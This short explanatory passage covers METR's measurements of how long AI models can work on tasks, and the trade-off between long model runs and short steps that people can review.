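METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks this progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

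A 2,500-hour job splits into 10,000 pieces if each worker's context is limited to 15 minutes of work, but only about 93 if the limit is 27 hours. With fewer handovers, workers write fewer explanations and have fewer chances to misunderstand one another. A worker with 27 hours could also do many of the earlier exercises in Stuhlmüller's mathematics textbook before attempting the hard one.

But a model fails half the time on tasks at this limit, so without checking, 93 such pieces would almost never all succeed. Checking is also harder, because a person could review 15 minutes of reasoning at a glance but may need days to review 27 hours of work. For many tasks, developers may now have to choose between a long run that does the work better and a tree of short steps that people can inspect.
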